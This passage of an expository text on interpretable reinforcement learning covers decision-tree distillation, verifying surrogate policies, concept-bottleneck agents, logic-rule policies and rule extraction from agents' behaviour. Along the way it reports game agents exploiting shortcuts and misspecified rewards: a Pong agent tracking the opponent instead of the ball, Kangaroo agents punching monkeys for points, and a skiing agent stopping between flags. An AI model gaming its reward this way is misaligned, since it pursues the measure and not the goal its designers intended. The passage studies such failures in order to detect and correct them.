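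### A proof about the tree is not a proof about the network

In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues report that the original network does not lose in the case where the tree loses, so the tree acquired the fault while learning to imitate the network. They add that they cannot know whether the network loses in other cases.

Anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would therefore have blamed the network for a fault it didn't have. The opposite mistake, assuming that the network shares the tree's strengths, is more dangerous. The repaired tree provably never loses, but the network might still lose from a starting position that nobody has tried. A proof about a surrogate applies to the agent only if the surrogate takes the agent's place. Once the tree makes the decisions, its own structure explains them, and the network has served only to train it. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022),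 who extended VIPER to teams of agents in *MAVIPER*, say that they evaluate how well the trees perform because they intend to deploy the trees and not the networks.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, calculated how much high fidelity would help to close the gap. They studied networks that control a team of five simulated drones, which exchange messages and hunt for three targets on a grid. They fitted a tree to each network, with an average fidelity of 97.9%, and used a model checker to estimate the probability of a collision within 200 steps. With the trees in control, the estimate was 0.3%, below their limit of 1%.

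In the worst case, every disagreement between the tree and the network leads to a collision. If they disagree in a fraction ε of states and an episode has H steps, the network's collision probability is at most p + H × ε, where p is the tree's collision probability. With the measured values, this is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203. The bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To bring the bound below 1%, ε would have to be below 0.007 / 200 = 0.000035, which requires a fidelity above 99.996%.

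Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. They conclude that the safety properties transfer from the trees to the networks. The agreement is encouraging, especially since only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. But the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, which would have given the same result without the trees. Even the figure for the trees is not a strict guarantee, because the model includes estimates of how the other drones behave, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that these estimates are conservative.

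*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a compromise in which a verified program runs alongside the network as a shield that can override unsafe actions. The network can keep its better performance, but the guarantee depends on the program staying in place.

The speed comparison in the VIPER study also involves two different agents. Bastani and colleagues measured robustness, meaning how far every feature of a state can shift without changing the action. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a set of limits on the features, so a computer can calculate the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, needed between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. But it was checking a separate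 network, trained on the seven numbers for this comparison, because the network that taught the tree read images. The result supports the claim that trees are easier to verify than networks, but it doesn't measure how long it takes to verify the network that taught the tree. The timings are also old, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes a rapidly growing body of work on verifying neural policies.

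### How long the guarantee lasts

Deploying the tree removes the gap between surrogate and agent, but the proof may still cover less than a user would expect. Bastani and colleagues also verified a tree for cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score. Z3 proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a simplified, linear version of the physics. The proof could not use a repeating cycle, as the one for the simplified Pong did.

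*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after those ten steps. Its method follows whole sets of states instead of single ones. It starts with a box, a range of values for each feature, such as a pole angle between −0.05 and 0.05. If the tree pushes left for negative angles and right for positive ones, the method cuts the box at zero and calculates where each half can end up after its push. It then encloses each result in a new box and repeats the process. The new boxes are slightly too large, so the method may raise a false alarm. But if no box contains a fallen pole, the tree is safe for all the steps calculated.

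König and colleagues extracted trees with VIPER and chose three with nearly perfect scores. All three passed the safety check for ten steps, as in the original study, but none passed for 200. For two of them, the researchers found actual starting states from which the agent fails before step 200. One of these trees fails from only 12 in 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. The average score is a poor guide to safety here, even though cart-pole rewards the agent only for staying safe.

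They then used the verifier's findings in training. Their method traces each possible failure back to earlier states from which the agent might still recover, and starts half of the new training episodes there. The trees in this experiment learned directly by reinforcement learning, not by imitating a network, so every proof was about the agent itself. On cart-pole, the average number of steps the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. It could not prove any tree safe for 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

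On a task in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably succeeds from every starting position. Ordinary retraining, with the same repeated checks but without the verifier's failure cases, produced such a tree in 46 of 60 runs. Using the failure cases helped, but most of the success on this task came from repeated training and checking.

### Trees too large to follow

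A tree can be verified even if people can't read it. Kohler and colleagues object that deep trees from VIPER aren't simulatable, because people can't work through them to explain the actions. For the more complex task of making a simulated two-legged robot run, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 9,757 nodes, which nobody will read in full.

The objection is strongest for questions about general behavior. The 769-node Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves, so a full description of its behavior takes 385 rules. A single decision is easier to explain. Bastani and colleagues limited the depth to 16, so no action depends on more than 16 tests, which a patient person can read. Farooq and Iqbal use this in their own trees, which have about 1,800 tests for each drone. They suggest that auditors look only at the paths leading to collision-prone leaves, which form partial trees of 8 to 15 nodes.

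Starting with a small tree would be better, but imitation is a poor way to get one. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show why with a game in which the agent must cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into holes. The best unrestricted policy often goes through the right side of the lake. A tree with seven tests can't reproduce that route and never reaches the right side, but VIPER still uses some of the tree's few leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. Too few remain for the holes on the left, where the small tree goes.

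Vos and Verwer search for the best tree of a given size without a teacher. They define x(s, a) as how often the agent takes action a in state s, counting later steps slightly less. The total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of x(s, a) times the reward for taking a in s. A solver maximizes this sum under three sets of constraints. The agent must leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, under the probabilities in the environment model. Each node of the tree must have exactly one test or one action. And x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree chooses action a in state s. While searching, the solver also calculates an upper limit on the total reward of any tree of that size. When its best tree reaches this limit, that tree is proven to be optimal for its size.

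They tried this on 13 small tasks, limiting the trees to seven tests and the search to two hours. In 8 tasks the trees came close to the best possible policy of any size, and in 7 the solver proved that it had found the best tree. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, their tree scored 0.68 on the largest frozen lake and VIPER's scored 0.19. Two hours were too short for tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, and their tree scored 0.43 compared with 0.80 for VIPER's. So small trees are often enough for small tasks, but the method requires a complete model of the environment, and the search becomes much slower as the number of states grows.

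Researchers have since extended the search to larger problems. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports a solver that is orders of magnitude faster than the earlier approach. For a model with 1.5 million states, the solver shrank an existing tree by 90% while losing 1% of the optimal performance. *SPOT* (2025) speeds up the search by alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it, with a method that rules out whole groups of trees at once.

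### Short programs that people can edit

INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, imitates a network much as VIPER does, but makes trees smaller by also allowing tests that compare the difference between two features with a threshold. Suppose a Pong agent should move up whenever the ball is higher than its paddle, and each can be at one of eight heights. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs at least 14 tests to state this rule, because it has to deal with each paddle position separately. INTERPRETER can state it with a single test of whether the ball's height minus the paddle's height is greater than zero.

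INTERPRETER then converts the tree into a short Python program of nested if-statements. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on 6 of 8 Atari games. They failed on two simulated walking and hopping robots, and no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network on Tennis. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, mostly performed as well as the networks they imitated, but did much worse on two simulated running and walking robots.

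An engineer can correct a short program directly. According to the manual for the submarine game Seaquest, players should rescue divers, but the agent is rewarded for killing enemies and not for collecting divers. Kohler and colleagues added one line to a 32-node program that makes the submarine go up when a certain diver is present. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. They also corrected a Pong program by replacing a variable that tracked the opponent's paddle with one that tracked the ball. For Tennis, they extracted a 32-node program for each side of the net and added a rule to choose between them, which worked better than a single 64-node program.

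These edits change only the program, so the submarine would still ignore the divers if the network remained in control. Editing a surrogate therefore has the same limit as verifying one.

A short program can also reproduce a policy's actions without showing how the policy chose them. In another experiment, Kohler and colleagues imitated a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which prescribes fixed amounts of fertilizer on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. The program reproduced the expert's actions with 100% accuracy. But the expert's rule depends only on the date, while the program subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen and compares nitrogen with the weight of the grain. These quantities change together as the crop grows, so they can stand in for the date. An agronomist approved of the features the program used, so the program is plausible, but it doesn't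 faithfully describe the expert's rule. The two might well prescribe different actions if a drought slowed the plants' growth.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of readable policy in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* and found that none gave the best balance between performance and interpretability on every task. All of them also depend on the features they receive. In Seaquest, a program whose inputs omit the oxygen level can't learn to surface for air, even if the program is easy to read.

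## An agent built on named objects, and the shortcut it revealed

A readable policy can test only the features it receives, so some researchers start with features that a person can name. A concept bottleneck model, originally a kind of image classifier, computes its answer in two steps. One function, g, converts the input x into a short list of named concepts, such as an object's color and position. Another function, f, computes the answer from that list alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). For the vehicle, the list might contain only the distance ahead and whether the brake lights in front are on. A shadow on the road could then make the vehicle brake only by changing one of those entries.

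*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to agents that play Atari games. A player has to know how objects relate to each other, such as how far the ball is from the paddle, so the agents have two bottlenecks in a row, one for objects and one for relations. These agents are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents.

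### From an image to a rule

Suppose a SCoBot is playing Pong and the ball is coming towards it. Measured in pixels from the top of the screen, the agent's paddle is at 120, the opponent's at 90 and the ball at 92. The agent chooses its action in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each entry has a category, such as "ball", and properties such as size, color, and present and previous position.
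2. A fixed set of functions, which a person has chosen, computes relations from this list, including distances and speeds. Here the opponent's paddle is 30 pixels above the agent's, and the ball is 28 pixels above it.
3. An action selector receives these numbers and chooses to move up, move down or stay.

The selector starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. VIPER then fits a decision tree to the trained network, and the tree replaces the network. In the state above, the path through the tree might be "the opponent's paddle is more than 10 pixels higher than the agent's, so move up." These numbers are invented, but real paths look similar. In a skiing game, one SCoBot turned right because its signed horizontal distance to the left flag was greater than 15 pixels.

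Restricting the agent to named quantities provides a built-in explanation, because the network and the tree receive no other input and so nothing else can affect the action. The tree's tests are a built-in explanation only when the tree itself plays, as it did for the main scores that Delfosse and colleagues report. When the network plays, the tests are a surrogate explanation of its choices.

The two kinds of selector also use the concepts differently. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the objects' properties, the trees got worse on six of nine games, but the networks got noticeably worse on only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions by itself, and presumably other quantities that nobody has named, so named inputs alone don't make its decisions readable.

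### The opponent's paddle stands in for the ball

Delfosse and colleagues examined a decision path of a Pong agent with access to all the concepts. The path suggested that the agent was positioning its paddle based on the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball.

This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, their heights had a correlation of 0.996. An agent that copies the opponent's height therefore ends up near the ball, and the reward gives it little reason to track the ball instead. Delfosse and colleagues also mention that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

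They then ran an intervention test by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. If the tree's path gave the real reason, the agent should fail, and it did. An ordinary network that played from pixels also failed. Saliency maps of such networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have concluded that the networks were playing for the right reasons.

To correct the agent, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects, so the new agent had to learn without it. In the ordinary game, random play scores −20.7 on average and human players score 14.6.

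| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network playing from pixels | 16.4 | Level of random play |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | Level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The ordinary scores are almost the same, so comparing them could not have revealed the shortcut. The corrected agent can't see where the opponent is, but it can still win by playing steep shots that are hard to catch.

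A network that plays from pixels might fail when the opponent is hidden simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) kept the opponent visible but froze it whenever the ball was heading for the agent, so the opponent's vertical position no longer showed where the ball was going. A pixel-based network trained with the same algorithm as the SCoBots scored 18 on ordinary Pong and −15 on this version. A frozen opponent is still unfamiliar, but this result is better evidence that the network had been relying on the opponent to find the ball.

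Training a pixel-based network on games with a hidden opponent could also remove the shortcut, but someone would first have to suspect that the shortcut existed. Delfosse and colleagues suspected it because their agent had a readable path, and they could correct it by deleting one entry from the named list. They report that giving the agent extra reward for staying level with the ball also worked.

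### Corrections that go wrong

People can also make bad corrections. Delfosse and colleagues removed concepts they considered unimportant from the agents for all nine games. In Boxing, they removed the objects' previous positions, among other things, and the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. The study doesn't isolate the cause, but the agent may well have needed some of the information they removed.

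Skiing shows a similar problem with rewards. The game gives its large reward for passing between flags only at the end of a run, so agents have trouble learning what earned it. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, and they then added a reward for speed. With the final version of these rewards, the agent averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for the agent without guidance and −17,098 for random play.

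In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured child, but agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points. Adding a reward for moving towards the child produced agents that completed the level. The tree can show that an agent is going after monkeys, but a person has to know that this isn't the purpose of the game.

### The argument for built-in explanations

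The Pong case supports Rudin's argument for interpretable models. If an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it is wrong for some inputs, and readers usually can't tell which. In Pong, the maps of an opaque network looked right but were misleading, while the path through a decision tree revealed the shortcut.

The evidence for her other claim, that readable models often perform as well as opaque ones, is weaker. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as pixel-based networks on all nine games, although in Boxing the guided SCoBots scored 69.0 and the networks 90.3. The networks were also sometimes a weak baseline. In Kangaroo, the guided SCoBots averaged 4,050 and the networks 790, but networks trained with the same algorithm averaged 13,297 on an older version of the game environment. The results show that agents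 built on named concepts can play these games well, but not that naming the concepts never lowers performance.

A more basic difficulty is that the object extractor may be opaque. Extraction needed almost no explanation in these experiments, because the software read the objects' positions directly from the game's memory. A vehicle has to find objects in camera images, usually with a neural network. If that network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the explanation "it braked because a pedestrian was 10 metres ahead" leaves out the error. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse extractor by dropping 5% of detections and adding small random errors to positions. Agents with neural selectors learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. This suggests that agents can cope with a flawed extractor, but its mistakes are still just as hard to explain.

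A concept can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose one network estimates how likely it is that the road is wet, another decides whether to brake, and the two train together. The first might learn to output 0.91 when the road is wet and a pedestrian is near, and 0.90 when the road is wet and empty. If the second brakes only at 0.91, the explanation "because the road was wet" is false, even though the concept's value looks reasonable. In SCoBots, fixed functions compute the relations, so the relations can't leak in this way. A learned object extractor could still leak if it trained together with the selector, but Delfosse and colleagues train the parts separately.

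The number labeled as the opponent's position in Pong really was that position, so the shortcut wasn't leakage in this sense. The number was useful only because of what it implied about the ball. The decision path correctly showed which quantity the agent used, but the researchers had to study the opponent's movements to find out why the shortcut worked.

The designer's vocabulary is a further limit, because neither the agent nor its explanation can use anything missing from it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the route depends on the maze, which SCoBots cannot represent. Delfosse and colleagues leave mazes to future work. A larger vocabulary would help, but would also give the agent more correlated features to use as shortcuts.

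### New colors and new game dynamics

Blüml and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether agents that work with objects avoid shortcuts. Their software, HackAtari, changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most of the variations they chose should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Failure on an easier game suggests that the agent had learned a shortcut, whereas an agent that fails on a harder one may lack skill.

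They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each, and analyzed data from 128 participants. Each person practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The table shows average scores before and after the change for four of the games. The masked agent received images that marked only which pixels belonged to an object.

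| Change to the game | Pixel-based network | Masked agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player colored red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball colored red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

New colors had almost no effect on the masked agent, since a mask contains no colors. The agent also did fairly well against the frozen opponent, but failed completely in Kangaroo. In general, agents that worked with objects withstood visual changes, but their scores dropped sharply on most games whose dynamics had changed.

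SCoBots had the smallest overall loss of any agent, about 20% of their score relative to expert players. For individual games, Blüml and colleagues measured how much of its advantage over random play an agent lost. For example, random play scores −20.6 against the frozen opponent, and the pixel-based network's advantage over that score shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85%. SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Named concepts therefore seem to help, but an agent can still learn to rely on the wrong ones.

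Something besides working with objects also helped. IMPALA, an agent that plays from pixels with a more complex network, dropped only from 9 to 6 against the frozen opponent, and its average across the variations stayed above human level.

The failures don't all have the same cause. In Kangaroo, an agent that never learned to climb can't score without monkeys to punch, so it probably learned the wrong goal rather than a misleading cue. The Pong agents had the right goal but inferred the ball's position from the opponent's paddle.

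The comparison with people also has limits. People always played the variation last, so they had more practice by then, and they could adapt while playing it, whereas the agents' policies were fixed. People also scored poorly on the ordinary game of Pong, about the same as the pixel-based network after its collapse. The study is good evidence that agents depend on details of the games they trained on, but weaker evidence of how far people surpass them.

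### Logic rules with adjustable weights

SCoBots get their readable rules by fitting a tree to a trained network. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, had earlier built an agent called NUDGE in which logic rules choose the actions during training as well as afterwards. In one of their games, GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One of its rules is

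right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1).

The sign ":-" means "if", the commas mean "and", and ¬ means "not". The agent should go right if it has no key and there is a key to its right. O1 and O2 are variables that can stand for any object, so a rule about enemies applies to five enemies as well as to one.

NUDGE gives each condition a value between 0 and 1, where ordinary logic would make it either true or false, so "close by" can be partly true at a middling distance. Suppose the agent certainly has no key, and the value for a key on the right is 0.9. Multiplying these values gives the rule for going right a value of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Another rule, for jumping when an enemy is close, has a value of 0.2. If both rules have the same weight and there are no other actions, softmax gives going right a probability of e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.2), or about 0.67.

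When several rules recommend the same action, NUDGE combines their values v₁, …, vₙ into

γ log(e^(v₁/γ) + … + e^(vₙ/γ)),

which is close to the largest of the values when γ is small. All these calculations are smooth, so NUDGE can learn its weights from reward by small adjustments, as a neural network does. Researchers call such a policy differentiable.

The agent also needs rules to put weights on. An earlier method by Jiang and Luo generated every rule that fitted a template, and the number of rules grew exponentially with the number of objects and relations. NUDGE instead uses a trained neural network to guide its search for rules. It starts with simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the candidates whose actions agree best with the network's. It then gives the selected rules random weights and trains them on reward. The network influences which rules NUDGE considers, but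 the rules alone choose the actions, so they are a built-in explanation.

Guidance kept the rule sets small, with 5 rules for GetOut, 6 for a game about fish and 8 for a game about treasure chests. Without it, the agent for the fish game had 30 rules and the one for the treasure game had 40, and both still played worse.

NUDGE also performed well in altered games. Trained on GetOut with one enemy, it scored 3.60 in a larger world with five enemies, while a neural network scored −20.88, barely above random play. When the chests had new colors, NUDGE scored 5.63 and the network 0.83. Both received the same lists of objects, so the rules explain the gap. This fits the HackAtari finding that objects alone aren't enough. However, the researchers designed these games to require reasoning about relations and supplied a vocabulary suited to the games, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

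In a third test, the fish had to eat green fish and avoid red ones, instead of eating smaller fish and avoiding bigger ones as before. After a person replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same color" in NUDGE's rules, NUDGE scored 3.26, while the unedited network scored −0.37. This shows how easily people can edit the rules, but not that NUDGE would have adapted without help.

### How much the rules explain

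Several of NUDGE's rules may contribute to one action, so a single rule is only part of the reason. Delfosse and colleagues use gradients to measure how strongly each condition affected the choice. In one state where the agent went right, the important conditions were that it had no key and the key was to its right.

They applied the same method to a neural network in the same state, and the method gave high scores to the key's horizontal position and velocity. They consider velocity irrelevant and conclude that NUDGE gives better explanations. But judging an explanation by what ought to matter tests only its plausibility. The network may really have used the key's velocity, in which case the odd explanation is faithful and reveals a fault in the network. Changing the velocity and watching the network's action would help to settle whether it did.

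Names can make a rule look more informative than it is. Delfosse and colleagues label some actions with a purpose, such as going right "to key", to make the rules clearer. But the rule contains only conditions and an action, and it would work the same way under any other label, so the label is a person's interpretation. Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that NUDGE can match a neural policy only if its language has enough words for the relevant objects and relations.

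Later systems try to relax that limit. Shindo and colleagues' BlendRL combines logic rules with a neural policy. According to Blüml and colleagues, it uses a language model to generate the predicates, the basic terms from which rules are built. The neural policy can handle situations that the predicates can't describe, but the rules explain only the part of such a decision that they contributed.

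*Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) uses differentiable rules to pretrain neural agents, and reports that these agents outperform the comparison methods on a version of Atari with continuous controls. If a pretrained network later acts without the rules, the rules describe part of its training but no longer explain each action.

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) keeps logic rules as the policy and learns them by imitation. Neural networks turn raw Atari images into symbols. Records of where people looked help during training but aren't needed afterwards. The rules are readable, but a neural network still determines which symbols they receive.

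## Logic rules and state machines inferred from an agent's behaviour

NUDGE's rules choose the agent's actions. Researchers can also infer rules from a trained agent's behaviour, by recording its states and actions and searching for rules that pick the same actions in the same states. This needs only the recording, so it works on an agent of any design, whereas VIPER has to query the network for its action in each state the tree reaches. The inferred rules are a surrogate, though, and can match the agent's actions without reflecting how it chose them.

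### Rules for six steps of driving

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning that searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. For an agent, the examples are its recorded decisions. The search also uses background facts, which hold in every example, and a vocabulary of predicates that a person chose. The goal is the shortest set of rules that implies every action the agent took and none that it passed over.

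Suppose the vehicle can only brake or keep its speed, and six recorded steps look like this:

| Step | Distance ahead | Road | Brake lights in front | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | far | dry | off | keep |
| 2 | near | dry | off | keep |
| 3 | near | dry | on | brake |
| 4 | near | wet | on | brake |
| 5 | far | wet | on | keep |
| 6 | far | wet | off | keep |

The rule "brake :- distance(near)" is too general. It correctly implies braking at steps 3 and 4, but it also implies braking at step 2, where the vehicle kept its speed. A rule that tests only the brake lights fails at step 5. Braking needs both conditions, and keeping the speed needs two rules, so the shortest set that fits is

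brake :- distance(near), lights(on).
keep :- distance(far).
keep :- lights(off).

The road was wet in half of the steps, but the rules don't mention it because they fit the record without it.

### From an agent's runs to answer set programs

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, used this approach on agents trained by reinforcement learning. They wrote the rules in answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver computes an answer set from facts and rules. For rules as simple as these, the answer set consists of the facts and everything that follows from them by the rules. At step 3 the facts are distance(near), road(dry) and lights(on). The first rule adds "brake" and no rule adds "keep", so the answer set consists of the three facts and "brake".

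Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent and record its state and action at each moment.
2. Translate each state into predicates with a function that a person has written. For example, a distance of 12 metres might become distance(near).
3. Turn each moment into an example. The translated state is its context, the answer set must contain the action the agent took, and it must not contain any other action.
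4. Give the examples to ILASP, a program that learns answer set programs. It looks for the rules with the fewest atoms (basic statements such as "brake" or "lights(on)") that meet the requirements of every example.

The translation in step 2 discards information, which can make a perfect fit impossible. Suppose that at a seventh step, as at step 4, the object is near, the road is wet and the lights are on, but the vehicle keeps its speed because the object is 19 metres away instead of 8. Steps 4 and 7 then have the same description but different actions, so no rules of this form can fit both.

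A learner for real agents therefore has to tolerate some examples that it can't explain. Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025) had already learned rules from such noisy examples in *Online Inductive Learning from Answer Sets for Efficient Reinforcement Learning Exploration*. They learned the rules after each batch of Pac-Man training games and used them to guide the agent's exploration in the next batch, which considerably increased its reward.

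### Four measures, computed on the six steps

Veronese and colleagues define four measures for rules learned in this way. The activation rate of an action a is

(steps where the agent chose a and the rules imply a) / (steps where the agent chose a).

The rate for the three driving rules is 2/2 = 1 for braking and 4/4 = 1 for keeping the speed. A single rule can also have a rate. For example, the rule "keep :- distance(far)" covers steps 1, 5 and 6, which are 3 of the 4 steps where the vehicle kept its speed, so its rate is 3/4 = 0.75.

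A serious weakness of this measure is that it doesn't penalise overly general rules. The rule "brake :- distance(near)" also has a rate of 2/2, because its error at step 2 isn't counted. Even a rule that recommends braking in every state would have a perfect rate. The measure needs to be paired with the share of a rule's recommendations that the agent followed, which is only 2/3 for the overly general rule. Veronese and colleagues also write that the rate for a whole rule set is the sum of the rates for its actions or for its rules. In this example the two sums are 2 and 2.5, so it isn't clear how to read their percentages for whole rule sets, except as a comparison over time.

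Feature coverage is the share of the rules' conditions that mention a given feature. The driving rules contain four conditions, two about distance and two about brake lights, so each of these features has a coverage of 0.5 and the road has 0. The measure does not account for how often each rule applies.

The other two measures compare two sets of rules. Suppose that earlier in training the vehicle braked for anything near, and ILASP described it with "brake :- distance(near)" and "keep :- distance(far)". Syntactic distance compares the bodies of the rules, meaning the conditions to the right of ":-". For each action it is

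1 − (bodies in both sets) / (different bodies in either set).

The two sets share no body for braking, so the distance is 1 − 0/2 = 1. They share one of the two bodies for keeping the speed, so that distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The average distance is 0.75.

Semantic distance applies the same formula to the answer sets that the two sets of rules produce in the same state, then averages over states. If only the actions in the answer sets count, the early and late rules disagree completely at step 2 and agree everywhere else, so the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. The rules recommend mostly the same actions even though they look very different. Syntactic distance is harsh because it counts a rule body as entirely new when a limit changes from 20 metres to 19. Semantic distance avoids this, but it depends on the sample of states. If half the states in the traffic resembled step 2, the semantic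 distance would be 0.5.

### A junction, a warehouse and an opponent

The first experiment, Intersection, simulated a car crossing a junction among other vehicles. The car could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The activation rate was high for speeding up and slowing down but lower for holding speed, which Veronese and colleagues attribute to the variety of situations in which a car holds its speed. Most conditions in the rules concerned the distance to other vehicles and whether one was crossing. The predicates for a vehicle directly in front or in the same lane rarely appeared. The agent may still have responded to the vehicle in front, because ILASP is biased towards short rules and can leave out the "in front" predicate if a vehicle in front is usually also close.

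The second experiment, RWARE, had two robots in a warehouse of 11 by 10 cells with 32 shelves. Two shelves at a time were due for delivery, and the robots earned rewards only for delivering those. The activation rate of the rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules left most of the robots' behavior unexplained. The rate rose strongly for picking up and putting down shelves but stayed nearly constant for movements. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to describe because they are interchangeable, as when a robot turns right by turning left three times.

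One robot's final description had ten rules. One sensible rule sends the robot forward when it carries nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Another sends it forward when it carries a requested shelf and the other robot is anywhere in view to the east. That condition is hard to see as a reason to move forward, and may only reflect where the robots usually were. Veronese and colleagues say a third rule tells the robot to load when it is one cell directly below a requested shelf, but the rule they print requires requested shelves at distance 0 to the east and to the south, so even a readable rule can mislead if readers replace what is written with something that makes more sense.

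Veronese and colleagues also tested which predicates mattered by changing their values at random, for example from "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and recalculating the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed the predicates for what the robot was carrying and where the requested shelves were. Because the test changes only the facts given to the rules and keeps the robots' recorded actions the same, it identifies what the rules depend on. An intervention test of the robot would change its load and observe what the network does.

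They then applied the rules to runs in other warehouses, including one with 80 shelves on a grid of 20 by 10 cells. The activation rates generally fell, especially in the larger warehouses, but the rate for loading stayed high. The loading rules may therefore be worth reusing when training robots for harder tasks.

In the third experiment, Simple Adversary, two defenders had to stay close to one of two landmarks and keep an opponent away from it. The opponent didn't know which landmark was the right one. The defenders had the same task, but the semantic distance between their rules was almost as large as the distance between a defender's rules and the opponent's. This was probably because each defender covered a different landmark. The comparison with the opponent is less informative, because the predicate "agent_0" refers to the opponent in a defender's rules and to a defender in the opponent's.

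In both the warehouse and the game with the opponent, the distances between rule sets kept changing after the agents' total reward had levelled off. Veronese and colleagues infer that the policies were still changing. This is plausible, since different policies can earn equal rewards. For example, two vehicles that differ only at step 2 might both arrive on time without a collision. But the learned rules can also change because ILASP received a different sample of runs, particularly when the rules fit the agent so loosely. The distance between rules learned from two recordings of the same unchanged policy would be a useful baseline, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's repeated training runs for attention.

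### Two different agents with the same rules

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the agent uses the rules. Suppose vehicle A checks the distance and the brake lights, while vehicle B brakes when the gap to the car in front is shrinking quickly. The vocabulary has no predicate for a shrinking gap. If the gap shrinks quickly only at steps 3 and 4, both vehicles produce the same six-step record. ILASP then receives identical examples and returns identical rules. The activation rate is 1 for both vehicles, and both distance measures between them are 0.

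An intervention can distinguish A from B. If a car close ahead drives at a steady speed with its brake lights stuck on, A brakes and B doesn't. The rules correctly summarize B's behavior in the recorded states, but an engineer who used them to predict what B does in this one would be wrong.

A realistic example is the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle, which stays almost level with the ball. If the vocabulary had included the ball but not the opponent, a learner would probably have found rules for following the ball. These rules would have fitted ordinary games well, and recording more ordinary games would have done little to expose the mistake.

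### State machines for agents with memory

Rules about the present state can't fully describe an agent with memory. Suppose the vehicle brakes while the lights in front are on and for one step after they go off. When the lights are off, it brakes or keeps its speed depending on whether they were on one step earlier.

A Moore machine can describe this. It consists of a finite set of memory states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each memory state and observation. The vehicle needs three memory states, which could be called "cruise", "braking" and "release". It keeps its speed in "cruise" and brakes in the other two. If the lights are on, the next state is always "braking". If they are off, "braking" leads to "release", "release" leads to "cruise", and "cruise" leads back to itself.

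Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted such machines from recurrent networks, whose memory is a long list of numbers:

1. Run the network and record its memory and its internal description of each observation.
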